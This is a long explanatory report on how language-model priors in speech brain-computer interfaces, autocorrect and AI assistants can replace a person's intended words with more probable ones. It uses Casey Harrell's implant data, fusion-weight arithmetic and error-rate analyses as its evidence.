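# When AI interpreters of human intent overwrite what the person meant

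## What does it mean for a machine to read a person's intent?

Some machines take a weak or incomplete signal from a person and turn it into words or actions that should match what the person had in mind. The signal can be electrical activity in the brain, a few taps on a phone keyboard or a one-line instruction to an AI assistant. The signal alone seldom determines the message, so the machine uses statistics about what people usually say to fill the gaps. This usually helps, but when a person has something unusual to say, the machine may produce a more ordinary message instead.

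Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cannot reliably move his mouth or hands. In 2023 surgeons placed four small electrode arrays in the part of his brain that controls speech, and a computer now turns the recordings into text as he tries to talk. Harrell and Card describe an ordinary day with it in *Living life through a brain-computer interface*: emails, video meetings, reading to his daughter. After each sentence he can rate how well the machine did. He gave the rating "one word wrong" to a sentence that described the computer as "taking that attention and turning it into words on the screen".

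*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) lists the sentence among its examples but does not specify which word Harrell objected to. The most likely candidate is "attention", because a man describing a brain implant would more naturally say that it takes his "intention", which sounds almost the same but is less common in everyday English. If so, the system produced a more common word than the one he meant. Only Harrell can be certain, and the example does not show whether the language software caused the error or the brain recording was unclear.

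### Signal, prior and decoder

A decoder is a system that turns a person's signal into the words or actions the person probably intended. It combines signal evidence, which is what the signal indicates about the message, with a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each possible message before any signal arrives.

People do the same thing on a bad phone line. A friend says she is bringing her "g...t" to the party. The signal evidence is the sound, one syllable that starts with g and ends with t. The prior is the knowledge that people bring guests to parties more often than goats. Most listeners will hear "guest", and most of them will be right. But if she meant "goat", she will have to say it again. This report uses "overwriting" for that kind of mistake, where a message that is more likely under the prior replaces the intended one.

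In machines, the prior usually comes from a language model, software trained on large amounts of text to estimate which words tend to follow others. In Harrell's device, a neural network uses the brain recording to estimate, every 80 milliseconds, the odds of each speech sound he may be attempting. A language model then assembles the sounds into probable words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000, and when he stops speaking, a larger language model re-ranks the candidate sentences. These later steps combine the odds for each sound with the statistics of English. A number called the fusion weight sets how much influence the prior has relative to the signal evidence.

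Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, compare the language model in a speech neuroprosthesis to autocorrect. They accept that it brings in knowledge from outside the user's brain and can shift a message towards patterns common in the training text. But because decoding speech from the brain is error-prone, they see no need to restrain the model for the sake of the user's control, as long as it brings the output closer to what the user meant. They are warier of autocomplete, where the model writes ahead of the user. They would let each user choose between speed and control in that case, and choose differently for a chat and for legal testimony.

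### Four kinds of decoder

Speech implants such as Harrell's record from inside the skull. Most decode attempted speech, in which the user tries to move the lips and tongue. Others decode imagined speech, in which the user deliberately forms the words but doesn't try to articulate them.

Non-invasive brain recording avoids surgery but gets a poorer signal. Electrodes on the scalp pick up blurred activity, and functional MRI tracks changes in blood flow that lag well behind the thoughts. According to Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, decoders based on MRI mainly recover the gist of what someone heard, read or imagined, and depend on strong priors to do so. Decoded text all looks alike on the page, but it may be a word-for-word transcript, a reconstruction of the general meaning or a pick from a list of candidates, as Yang, Duan and colleagues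 (2026) point out in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*.

Predictive text has a much clearer signal, the letters a person has typed, and it uses its prior to correct them or suggest the next word.

An assistant that follows instructions has the clearest signal of all, since it receives every word as the person typed it, but it has to guess at what the person left out. Somebody who asks for a short speech for her brother's wedding may not mention that he hates jokes about his first marriage. The assistant will fill the gap with whatever wedding speeches usually contain. Its prior covers what people who make such requests tend to want, which may differ from what she wants.

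### Words, meaning and purpose

It makes little sense to ask whether an assistant preserved a person's exact words, so "what the person meant" needs to be broken down. The intended message is what the person was trying to say at the time. It can be described at three levels, which are the exact words, their meaning, and the purpose they serve.

Harrell marked another sentence as correct: "can you turn on the air conditioning i am getting hot". If the decoder had produced "could you put the AC on, it's warm in here", almost every word would be wrong, but nobody would mind because the meaning and purpose both come through. If it had only changed "on" to "off", ten of the eleven words would be right, but the request would be the reverse of what he meant. A sensible helper might still work out from "i am getting hot" that he wants to be cooler. Even if all eleven words reach a voice assistant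 intact, it could reply "Yes, I can" and leave the air conditioning off.

Brain decoders target different stages of speech production. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* (Sankaran and Chiong, 2026) describes speech as a chain that starts with concepts, spread widely over the cortex, and ends with commands to the muscles of the mouth and throat. A bilingual speaker's concept of a woman stays much the same in English and Chinese, but the mouth movements for the two words differ. A decoder that works from motor commands can therefore aim at exact words, while one that works from concepts can recover only the gist. Concept signals are also active while someone watches a film or thinks privately, so their presence does not show that the person wants to say anything.

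Slips of the tongue show that even an unaided speaker can succeed at one level and fail at another. A passenger may clearly say "left" when she means "right." A decoder that prints "left" reproduces her word but not her meaning, so whether it counts as accurate depends on which level is checked. Purpose is the least studied level in this field, and Khajehnejad and colleagues call the decoding of conversational goals and social intentions largely unexplored.

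The person may also have no finished sentence in mind to check the machine's output against. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, argue that speakers often start with a "hazy" intention, such as to agree or object, and find the words as they go. This is less worrying for an implant that decodes attempted speech, because a person trying to pronounce a word has already chosen it. Writing tools and assistants raise more concern because they may show people a full draft before they have decided what they want.

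### Random error, overwriting and changed intentions

An output can also differ from the intended message for more than one reason. In a random error, noise in the signal changes the output in no particular direction. Harrell marked as "incorrect" one sentence containing the phrase "the premium waters for the anna doll", and it is hard to imagine that a strong expectation produced it.

Overwriting shifts errors toward what the listener expects. If the friend on the phone said "goat" ten times, random mishearing would produce a mix of "coat", "ghost" and "goat", but a listener with a strong enough prior would hear "guest" every time. Taking a vote over the ten hearings would correct the random errors but not those caused by the prior. Pooling the ten sounds before applying the prior might work better, since the evidence then builds up while the prior counts only once. Sankaran and colleagues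 suggest something similar for implants, letting the user repeat a word or sentence so that the decoder can combine the attempts.

Applying the prior can cause both repairs and regressions. It makes a repair when it turns a garbled "guest" back into "guest", and a regression when it turns a correctly heard "goat" into "guest". Removing the prior would prevent the regressions but also lose all the repairs.

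In the remaining case, the person's intention itself changes. A woman starts an email meaning to call a colleague's plan "brave". Her keyboard suggests "great", and she decides that it will do and taps it. The email now matches what she intends, so the change is visible only when the email is compared with what she meant a few seconds earlier. This is not obviously a failure, since people revise their wording all the time and are sometimes glad of a better word. There is more reason for concern if the suggestions push many writers in the same direction.

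### Why overwriting is hard to notice

Random errors often produce a sentence that makes no sense, so the listener asks again. Overwriting removes this sign of error, because the sentences a language model favours are mostly ones that listeners find natural. Listeners judge whether a sentence sounds right by what people normally say, and the model learned its probabilities from much the same kind of language. Khajehnejad and colleagues make the related point that a strong language model can hide neural decoding errors behind plausible continuations. They add that a listener may be able to recover from a wrong sound, but a plausible wrong word can change what the person appears to have said.

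Another of Harrell's sentences reads "thank you and i will have this later". He marked it "one word wrong", but it is good English as it stands, and any of several words could be the wrong one. The device can also read its text aloud, so a listener would hear the wrong word in a digital version of his voice. Developers made that voice from recordings that predate the loss of his speech, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*.

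Oddness is not a reliable sign of error either. On the second day of testing, Harrell told his young daughter, "I'm looking for a cheetah." A stranger would have suspected a machine error, but she was dressed as a cheetah, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*. Harrell marked another odd sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as "mostly correct", but a reader can't tell whether "killer whales" is the part that's wrong.

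The user is better placed than the listener to notice altered words, provided there is time to look. Maslen and Rainey pointed out that people who text see a draft and must still press send. They expected implant users to speak continuously, with no draft to inspect, and thought these users might not be sure whether the device had altered their words. Harrell's device is closer to texting than they expected. The words appear on a screen, he can correct them, and he decides whether to have them read aloud. Yet one of the three improvements he most wants is a decoder that goes straight from brain to voice in real time, which would remove most of his time to check the words. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) also links voice output to the danger that a prior will pull speech towards probable text and away from the intended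 content. The review warns of a loss of agency where users lack explicit controls to start, stop, confirm and veto.

### Copy tasks and free use

Counting errors requires knowing what the person intended, so researchers usually use a copy task, in which a sentence appears on a screen, the participant tries to say it, and the researchers compare the output with the prompt. The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words intended. Harrell's sentence about attention had nineteen words, so if one word replaced another, its word error rate is one in nineteen, or about 5%. The air-conditioning request with "off" in place of "on" would have an error rate of one in eleven, or about 9%, and the harmless paraphrase would have a far higher error rate than either.

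A copy task fixes the exact words a participant is meant to produce, but very little else. The participant has no purpose beyond repeating the prompt, so the task cannot test whether the system preserves a purpose. If the prompts are ordinary sentences, the system's prior will mostly predict them correctly, so overwriting will have few chances to appear.

In free use, the person chooses the words, and only they know what they meant to say. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) tried to establish Harrell's intended words in early conversations by asking him, studying the context and examining the pattern of speech sounds that the decoder had detected, but some sentences remained unconfirmed. These methods are not equally reliable. Asking depends on his memory and patience, while the sound pattern is at least evidence from the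 signal. Context is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who uses it to infer what a person probably said relies on their own prior expectations, which may be biased in the same direction as the machine's.

Once Harrell was using the device at home without researchers, the team relied on his ratings. He could mark a sentence as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect, and he was told to be strict and count "cats" for "cat" as an error. He put the line between "mostly correct" and "incorrect" at roughly two thirds of the words being correct. Card and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that they had no independent way to check these ratings. The device also has a privacy mode that stops all recording, so the analysis excludes anything he said in that mode.

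Sentences that Harrell confirmed as correct also became training examples for later versions of the decoder, which gave him a good reason to rate carefully. If he confirmed an overwritten sentence by mistake, the decoder would learn from it as a record of what he had tried to say.

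## How does a strong prior replace an unusual message with a likely one?

Suppose a woman with a speech implant wants her bag and tries to say "purse". Her decoder contains a language model trained on text in which "nurse" is far more common than "purse". The two words differ only in their first sound, so the output depends on how clearly the electrodes pick up that sound and how heavily the decoder relies on what people usually say.

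### From brain activity to a sentence

Card and colleagues describe how the neural network that reads Harrell's brain activity assigns a probability to each of 41 options at each time step: the 39 sounds of American English, a silence, and a "blank" that means no new sound has begun. At the start of "purse", it might give 60% to "p", 20% to "n" and the rest to other sounds. Li, Le and colleagues (2024) found in *Brain-to-Text Decoding with Context-Aware Neural Representations and Large Language Models* that networks of this kind tend to confuse sounds that the mouth makes in similar ways, such as "sh" and "s".

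Next, a search program combines the sounds into candidate sentences. It uses an n-gram model, a simple language model that estimates the probability of each word from the few words before it. The search drops less promising candidates as it goes, so the prior already affects which ones remain. Li and colleagues warn that the remaining candidates can differ greatly from the sounds the person was attempting.

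A larger language model then gives every surviving candidate a new score, and the decoder shows the one with the highest total.

Cinà (2026), in *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring*, ran this procedure on 1,397 sentences that Harrell had attempted in copy tasks, keeping up to 100 candidates for each. The true sentence was among the candidates 89% of the time, but the search ranked it first only 68% of the time. So in 11% of cases the true sentence was missing from the list given to the larger model, and in another 21% it was on the list but ranked below another candidate. Not all of these errors are overwriting, since the brain recording itself may have pointed to the wrong sentence.

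Cinà then tried a model called Jev for the last step. Jev receives the whole list at once, with an instruction to choose the "most fluent, natural English sentence". This is close to telling it to overwrite what the person meant, and Cinà acknowledges that it could favour fluency over correctness. Even so, the word error rate on the test sentences fell from 8.1% to 7.5%, and when the true sentence and the most fluent one differed, Jev picked the true one more often.

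Li and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 write a corrected sentence from ten candidate sentences. Because the model can produce words that none of the candidates contained, they also gave it the decoded sounds to keep it closer to the evidence. After they fine-tuned it on examples of the task, the word error rate fell from 8.06% to 5.77%.

### Bayes' rule and the fusion weight

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine evidence with a prior. Herff, Heger and colleagues (2015), in *Brain-to-text*, applied it to recordings from the surface of the brain:

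P(W | X) = P(X | W) × P(W) / P(X)

Here W is a candidate sequence of words and X is the recorded brain activity. P(W) is the prior, and P(X | W) is the signal evidence, the probability of this recording if the person were trying to say W. P(X) is the overall probability of this recording, which is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The result, P(W | X), is the probability that the person was trying to say W, given the recording.

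In practice decoders add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, and they include a fusion weight, α:

score(W) = log P(X | W) + α × log P(W)

The decoder ignores the prior when α is 0 and follows Bayes' rule when α is 1. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the prior, so prior odds of 20 to 1 count as only about 4.5 to 1 when α is 0.5. Values above 1 exaggerate the prior.

The correct weight would be 1 if both sets of probabilities were accurate, but they usually aren't. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* reports that the confidence current decoders assign to their guesses does not reliably separate the right ones from the wrong ones. The neural network may also have learned word patterns from its training sentences, and if so, a language model at full weight counts those patterns twice. Developers therefore try many weights on practice sentences and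 keep the one that gives the fewest errors.

Metzger, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, worked with a man who had lost his speech after a stroke and spelled out sentences by silently attempting to say code words, such as "alpha" for "a". They assumed that their n-gram prior was "too strong" and used a parameter, α, to reduce its influence. They also had to add a bonus for each extra word, because a language model multiplies the sentence's probability by a number below one for every word, which makes short sentences more probable.

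Weights from different systems are hard to compare. The decoder that Cinà used applies its weight to the evidence rather than the prior. Its weight of 0.3 gives the same ranking as a weight of about 3.3 on the n-gram prior. When Cinà brought in Jev and retuned everything, the best weight on the evidence rose to 2.0, although the brain recordings hadn't changed.

### Nurse and purse

Suppose that over a few months the woman tries to say "nurse" 200 times and "purse" 10 times. The signal favours the word she is attempting 75% of the time and the other word the rest of the time, always by odds of 3 to 1.

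Without a prior, the decoder prints whichever word best fits the signal. It gets "nurse" wrong 50 times out of 200 and "purse" wrong an average of 2.5 times out of 10, so the error rate is 25% for both words.

The decoder can also use a prior that matches her habits exactly, 20 to 1 in favour of "nurse". When the signal favours "nurse" too, the combined odds are 60 to 1. When the signal favours "purse" 3 to 1, the prior outweighs it, leaving odds of 20 to 3 for "nurse", a probability of 87%. The decoder therefore prints "nurse" every time. It gets all 200 nurses right and all 10 purses wrong, and the total error rate drops to 4.8%.

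Using the prior corrects 50 instances of "nurse" that were misread from the signal alone, but it introduces errors in 7.5 instances of "purse" that were read correctly. The other 2.5 instances of "purse" are misread with or without the prior.

The fusion weight, α, determines which of these results she gets. When the signal favours "purse", the evidence puts that word ahead by ln 3, but the prior puts "nurse" ahead by α × ln 20. "Purse" wins only if α is below ln 3 / ln 20, or about 0.37.

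| Fusion weight | Probability the decoder gives "nurse" when the signal favours "purse" | "Nurse" wrong, of 200 | "Purse" wrong, of 10 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 50 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0 | 10 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 87% | 0 | 10 | 4.8% |

*Confidence-Ordering Reversal Under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) shows that a prior can correct an error only if the weighted advantage it gives the true candidate is at least as large as that candidate's deficit on the evidence. In this example, a misheard "nurse" has a deficit of ln 3, the same margin by which a correctly heard "purse" leads, so any weight large enough to correct the first will also change the second to "nurse".

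The trade-off is less severe in practice because real signals vary in strength. If one recording favoured "purse" by 50 to 1, "purse" would be the most likely word even under the full prior, with a probability of 71%. Pooling repeated attempts also helps, because three that each favour "purse" by 3 to 1 combine to give 27 to 1, which is enough to outweigh the prior.

A real language model also uses the surrounding words. After "I left my keys in my", it assigns "purse" a much higher probability than "nurse", so the prior favors "purse" even though it is the rarer word. After "where is my", the context does little to distinguish the two. Messages are most at risk when they are unusual for their context, even if they contain no rare words.

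### How a good average hides lost words

Weights below 0.37 give this decoder a word error rate of 25%, and weights above it give 4.8%. A team tuning for the lowest error rate would therefore choose a weight above 0.37, and the average would not show that the decoder no longer produced one of the woman's words.

Ordinary speech recognition, which works from sound, has a similar gap between common and rare words. The recogniser in *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) replaced 3.5% of all words with wrong ones, but it got 58.8% of the rarest words wrong. Those words made up about 1% of all the words spoken, so fixing them all would have lowered the overall error rate by only about 0.6 percentage points, and a developer watching that rate would have little reason to try.

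*Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) found a similar result with another recogniser, which missed 1.5% of common words and 32.9% of very rare ones in recordings of people reading aloud. Neither result isolates the effect of the prior, because a recogniser has also had fewer chances to learn how rare words sound.

A prior can rule out some words entirely. During live use, Metzger and colleagues' search discarded any candidate containing a word outside a 1,152-word list. This amounts to giving that word a prior of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, no signal is strong enough to bring it back. In simulations, expanding the list to more than 9,000 words raised the median share of wrong characters only from 6.13% to 8.23%.

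Harrell's decoder has a far larger vocabulary, but he still needs a way to enter words without it. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes an on-screen keyboard that he can use for passwords and proper nouns, which a typical collection of text may not contain. He also has a filter that censors adult language, which he can switch off.

### Whose habits does the prior describe?

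The prior of 20 to 1 came from the woman's own speech, but real decoders mostly use priors built from other people's language. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, for example, used an n-gram model built from OpenWebText2, a large collection of web text.

Suppose a man who sells handbags uses the same decoder and says "nurse" and "purse" 105 times each. The population prior still makes the decoder print "nurse" every time, so half the words are wrong, twice as many as with no prior. A prior fitted to his own speech would weight the two words equally, and the error rate would return to 25%. In this example, the population prior increases errors for anyone who says "purse" more than a quarter of the time.

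A speech implant's measured performance also depends on assumptions about what people want to say. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) compares existing systems against an explicit distribution of intended messages and finds that their performance changes with the kind of communication the user intends. A decoder that does well on small talk may do worse for someone who wants to discuss contract law.

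*Sensory sharpening and semantic prediction errors unify competing models of predictive processing* finds that human listeners adapt their predictions to the kinds of meaning a particular speaker tends to express, and suggests that speaker-specific models could improve brain decoders too.

There is some evidence that a better-matched prior helps, at least in ordinary speech recognition. *OWSM-Biasing* (2025) gave a recogniser a list of 100 words that might come up, such as personal names and technical terms. The list improved recognition of rare words, including words absent from the training data. An implant user could supply the names of relatives, colleagues and medicines in the same way.

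A prior can match the test sentences too closely, though. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* describes a speech implant whose language model was trained on the same predefined sentences used in the experiment. This makes those sentences easier to decode, but the results can't show how the decoder would treat other sentences.

A personal prior built from past conversations has a milder version of the same problem. A man who has talked about his garden for two years may one day want to talk about his divorce, but the prior will be adapted to talk about the garden. If he also used a privacy mode like Harrell's for his most sensitive conversations, the prior would contain the least information about them.

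### When an error becomes context

In free use, a language model relies on earlier words that came from the decoder itself. Suppose the woman says "I dropped my purse. The zip is broken." If the decoder outputs the first sentence as "I dropped my nurse", the language model will assign a higher probability to "the hip is broken", because "nurse" suggests an injury. That second error would make the first harder to notice, since the two sentences fit together.

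Zhang and Liu measured how much wrong context can hurt decoding. They used recordings from 27 people who listened to speech while sensors outside the head measured the brain's magnetic field. For each three-second stretch, the decoder had to choose which of 1,464 audio clips the person was hearing. A language model supplied the prior from the preceding words.

At a fusion weight of 0.5, giving the language model the true preceding words raised the share of correct choices by 11.20 percentage points. Giving it the decoder's own earlier guesses instead lowered the share by 0.69 points. The decoder's unaided guesses were right only 44% of the time, so much of that context was wrong. With the same guesses as context, a weight of 0.15 still raised the share by 1.25 points.

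A developer who tunes the weight with perfect context may therefore set it too high for real use. The danger may be greater than the experiment showed, because the context came from guesses made before the prior was applied. In a device that feeds its final output back into the language model, an overwritten word would directly affect the next prior.

### The case for a strong prior

Always printing "nurse" is still the best policy by one reasonable standard, the number of errors. The signal favours "purse" in 57.5 of the 210 attempts on average, and in 50 of those the woman actually said "nurse", so "nurse" is the better guess for anyone who knows only the signal and her habits. For any signal, choosing the most probable message gives the smallest chance of error, and so the fewest errors in total. This holds as long as the prior matches the user's real habits and the decoder estimates the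 strength of the evidence correctly.

When the signal is weak, a system without a strong prior may produce no usable message. When Metzger and colleagues took the most likely letter at each step and used no language model, 35.1% of the characters were wrong. The median word error rate was 100%, partly because this version put no spaces between words. Restricting the output to real words still produced sentences such as "Do no tooth at again" when the man had spelled "Do not do that again". The full system lowered the word error rate to 10.53%.

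The language model could not have done this alone. When the researchers replaced the letter probabilities decoded from the man's brain activity with random ones and changed nothing else, the results were far worse. The system gave the man a way to say his own sentences at a median of about 29 characters a minute, compared with 17 on his commercial typing device.

How much help a decoder needs depends on the quality of its signal. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) reports meaningful decoding of individual characters from implanted electrodes without an outside language model. But Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that decoders that target meaning instead of sounds may let the prior dominate. The evidence these decoders use has less detail that could contradict a plausible sentence.

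### When fewest errors is the wrong goal

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. A man who has trouble eating might try to tell his carer "I can swallow this" 200 times and "I can't swallow this" 10 times. If his signal is as weak as in the nurse example, a decoder with a full prior will output "I can swallow this" every time. It will be right 95% of the time, but the carer will learn nothing from it, because the output is the same whether he can swallow or not.

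The decoder could weigh how bad each mistake would be. When the signal favours "can't", the odds are still 20 to 3 that he said "can". Printing "can't" is better if missing a real "can't" is more than 20/3, or about 6.7, times as bad as a false alarm, which it surely is for a man at risk of choking. The decoder would then give about 50 false alarms for every 7 or 8 real warnings it caught. A carer might accept that at mealtimes, but it would be maddening in a chat about football.

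Rare messages can matter even when no one is in danger. A joke often depends on an unexpected word, and a person who disagrees with everyone in the room is by definition saying something unlikely. If a decoder loses jokes and disagreement, its user will sound more like other people, even if the decoder handles routine requests perfectly.

The best weight therefore varies with the person and the occasion, but developers normally choose a single value by minimising errors on a set of practice sentences. Cinà's study used 419 practice sentences, all from one man.

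## How often does a speech implant get the user's words wrong in daily life?

During nearly two years of use, mostly at home without researchers, Harrell's implant got just over half of his sentences completely right at the first attempt, by his own ratings. In copy tasks, it got more than 99% of the words right when he spoke aloud. Both figures can be true because the first counts whole sentences in everyday use, while the second counts individual words in copy tasks.

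### From one word in four to one in forty

In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023) reported what they believed was the first large-vocabulary speech implant. Their participant was a woman with ALS who could still make sounds but could no longer speak intelligibly. On each test day, she first attempted 260 to 480 practice sentences, which the team used to train the decoder. She then attempted new sentences at 62 words a minute. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the word error rate was 23.8%.

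Afterwards the team ran the same recordings through a better language model. The speech sounds decoded from her brain stayed the same, with 19.7% of them wrong, but the word error rate fell to 17.4%. The better model removed about a quarter of the word errors without any new information from her brain. This is a net figure, so the second model may have got some words wrong that the first got right.

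Harrell's results came soon afterwards and were much better. On his second day of use, after less than two hours of training data, the word error rate was 9.8% with a vocabulary of the same size. It averaged 2.5%, or one word in forty, in the study's last five test sessions, more than eight months after surgery. Card and colleagues suggest that he benefited from having twice as many electrodes in the speech areas, a better language model and possibly speaking slowly. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* warns against comparing error rates between studies unless the data, vocabularies and tasks match, so the drop from 23.8% to 2.5% shouldn't be attributed to better software alone.

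All these figures come from copy tasks, but Card and colleagues also tried to measure errors in sentences that Harrell chose himself. He produced 1,189 of them in his first 31 sessions. The team could establish what he had meant to say in 925 of these, and the word error rate in those 925 was 3.7%.

That left 264 sentences, more than a fifth, with no confirmed meaning. If they were the most garbled ones, leaving them out made the device look more accurate than it was. Card and colleagues suspect that 3.7% may instead be too high. In the one session where they checked every sentence with Harrell, the error rate was 2.5%, but that session had only 873 words, and the margin of error runs from 1.3% to 4.0%. Some overwritten words may also have gone unnoticed in the 925 sentences, because nobody had a reason to question a word that seemed plausible.

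### Two years at home

Harrell's 2026 results cover a far longer period. From day 281 after surgery, his care partners could start the system without a researcher present, and he used it on 364 of the next 397 days. Card and colleagues logged more than 3,800 hours of use, 183,060 sentences and nearly two million words. He averaged 56 words a minute with the implant, compared with six or seven with either of his other options, a head-controlled mouse or a carer who could interpret his speech.

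The device shows provisional words while he is trying to speak, then repeats the search and rescoring on the whole sentence once he stops. This typically takes the newest version 1.8 seconds, or about five seconds for sentences of 20 words or more. A correct provisional word could therefore change in the final sentence.

On day 361 the team also began giving the language model his recently decoded sentences, so that it could favour the candidate that best suited the conversation. Card and colleagues do not compare accuracy with and without this context. The context could help in most conversations but do harm after a badly decoded sentence, as Zhang and Liu's experiment with faulty context suggests.

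Harrell's ratings of the 183,060 sentences came out as follows:

| Rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Correct after he edited the text | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

"Mostly correct" presumably includes the sentences he marked "one word wrong", an option the team added at his request on day 303. The paper's summary combines the first three rows and reports that 92% of sentences were at least mostly correct. But by the same ratings, about 85,000 sentences contained an error when they first appeared, and about 62,000 still did when he moved on.

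The device also improved during the study. On day 412 the team fixed a bug in the software that retrains the decoder in the background, and accuracy rose immediately. Around day 600 the team switched to a more accurate neural network. The 53.3% is an average over all these versions, so the latest version probably does better.

### Why the copy task gives a better figure

In copy tasks, Harrell's implant was 99% accurate when he voiced the words at about 31 words a minute, and 96.5% accurate at about 50 words a minute when he spoke silently, moving his face without making a sound. The silent result is a fairer comparison with his daily use, because at home he gradually switched to silent speech, which tired him less. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, wrote that the implant gave him "99% accurate speech over two years of independent daily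 use", but that figure comes from the voiced copy tasks.

Accuracy on the copy task is measured per word, while he rated whole sentences, and one wrong word is enough to make a sentence wrong. His sentences at home averaged 10.7 words. If each word had a 96.5% chance of being right and errors were independent, about 68% of sentences of that length would be completely right (0.965^10.7). So most of the drop from 96.5% to 53.3% could come from scoring sentences instead of words.

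The rest suggests that the device made more errors at home. His corrections and ratings give a rough minimum for the word error rate there. He changed 31,557 words while correcting sentences. If every sentence he left as "mostly correct" or "incorrect" had only one wrong word, that would add about 62,000 errors, for a total of roughly 93,000 in 1.96 million words, or 4.8%. The true rate must be higher if his ratings are accurate, because he used "incorrect" for sentences with more than a third of the words wrong.

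Card and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy was not always as high in conversation as with prompted sentences. They link this to tiredness, speaking rate, sentence length and topic. Someone reading a prompt also doesn't have to think of what to say and can stop when the session ends, whereas Harrell sometimes used the device for up to 19 hours in a day.

Harrell's ratings had no independent check. When a reviewer asked about this, the team replied that they couldn't reasonably ask him what he had meant by every imperfect sentence, according to the *Peer Review File* published with the paper. Harrell also estimated that he pressed the wrong button for less than 1% of sentences.

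In written answers published as a supplement by Card and colleagues, the implant user also said he turned the rating feature off three or four times a week, sometimes because his chair was too far from the eye tracker and sometimes because he needed to talk quickly in an emergency. He estimated that the sentences he spoke with it off made up less than 1% of the total, so they barely affect the percentages. But they include some of the occasions when a wrong word could do the most harm.

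### What he could correct

At first, if the device got a word wrong, Harrell had to say the whole sentence again. On day 227 the team gave him a choice of the five most likely sentences, and on day 462 they let him replace single words. Later versions also let him add or delete words and type a replacement on an on-screen keyboard.

Peracha and colleagues tested three versions of the correction screen. The average time Harrell spent on a correction rose from 19 seconds to 34 and then 62, while the share of sentences he ended up marking fully correct went from 40% to 41% and then 59%. His own estimate was 30% to 40%, though he said he could almost always fix a word or two. Even with the best version, about four attempts in ten left an error in the sentence.

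At the implant user's usual speed, an average sentence takes about 11 seconds to say, but correcting it can take about a minute. Peracha and colleagues point out that a listener often understands a sentence with a small error, and that the user may want full accuracy only when he is writing a message or a report. This helps explain why he edited only 12.9% of his sentences until they were fully correct, although 46.7% contained errors.

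He also chose which sentences to correct. He normally checked whether a sentence with one mistake could be fixed, and once the team had told him how useful this was, he did it every time. If a sentence was "completely hot garbage", he marked it incorrect and moved on. The sentences he corrected were therefore already nearly right. They averaged 10.5 words, of which he changed 1.33, or 12.7% of the words overall. We can't apply that rate to the errors he left alone.

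The correction screen also relies on priors. When he selects a wrong word, the language model ModernBERT suggests replacements that fit the rest of the sentence. If a Scottish user tried to say "I dropped my sporran" and the decoder printed "I dropped my spoon", the list might leave out "sporran" and offer "phone", "keys" and "glasses", which are more common things to drop.

Other wrong words in the sentence make this worse, because the suggestions depend on them. Harrell can fix one word and then refresh the suggestions, or he can type a replacement himself. When he typed a replacement, he marked 76% of the sentences as fully correct, compared with 65% when he added words, deleted them or refreshed the suggestions. He may have typed mainly when he cared most about the result, so typing may not explain the whole difference.

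The five candidate sentences helped less often, accounting for 8.8% of his successful corrections, and he mostly used them for shorter sentences. Peracha and colleagues conclude that whole-sentence alternatives were often not good enough.

### Short sentences and exact words

Harrell said that sentences of about three words or fewer often go wrong because the decoder works much better with more context. He also thought that most of the completely incorrect sentences came from his "obsession about trying to get the exact right word", and said the data would look very different without those sentences.

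A long utterance is less likely to be perfect because it has more chances to include an error, but the surrounding words also make it less likely to fail completely. Harrell estimated that most sentences of more than ten words that he marked "mostly correct" had 85% to 95% of their words right. The longest perfectly decoded utterance had 215 words.

In a sentence of one or two words, the language model can use little besides how common each word is, which is a poor guide when the speaker means a rare word. If Harrell repeats a misread word on its own, he removes the context that might have made it more likely, and the decoder may fail again for the same reason.

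His account also affects how to read the 7.7% of sentences marked incorrect. If he tries one word five times and fails each time, one lost message may produce five incorrect sentences. The share of messages that the device completely failed to convey could then be lower than 7.7%, but those failures would be concentrated among the messages where he cared about the exact wording. No published breakdown tests his explanation, though he is in a better position to judge it than anyone else.

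### Fluent errors and nonsense

Card and colleagues printed nine sentences that contained errors, three for each of the lower ratings. These examples show that errors take very different forms, but they were selected, so their proportions can't be generalized to the other 85,000.

All three sentences marked "one word wrong" are readable English. In one of them, a delay would "require us to modify our classes to be ready in time". Other sentences are plainly broken, such as "very decision because you will see so many jokes". Harrell marked that one "mostly correct", which by his two-thirds rule means at least six of its nine words were right.

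Some errors mix nonsense with fluent phrases. One sentence that the user marked incorrect ends with "a button or a light one or i am a big deal". The sentence makes no sense, but its last five words would pass unnoticed on their own. A language model that favours likely sequences of words can produce a fluent phrase even when it doesn't match what the user meant.

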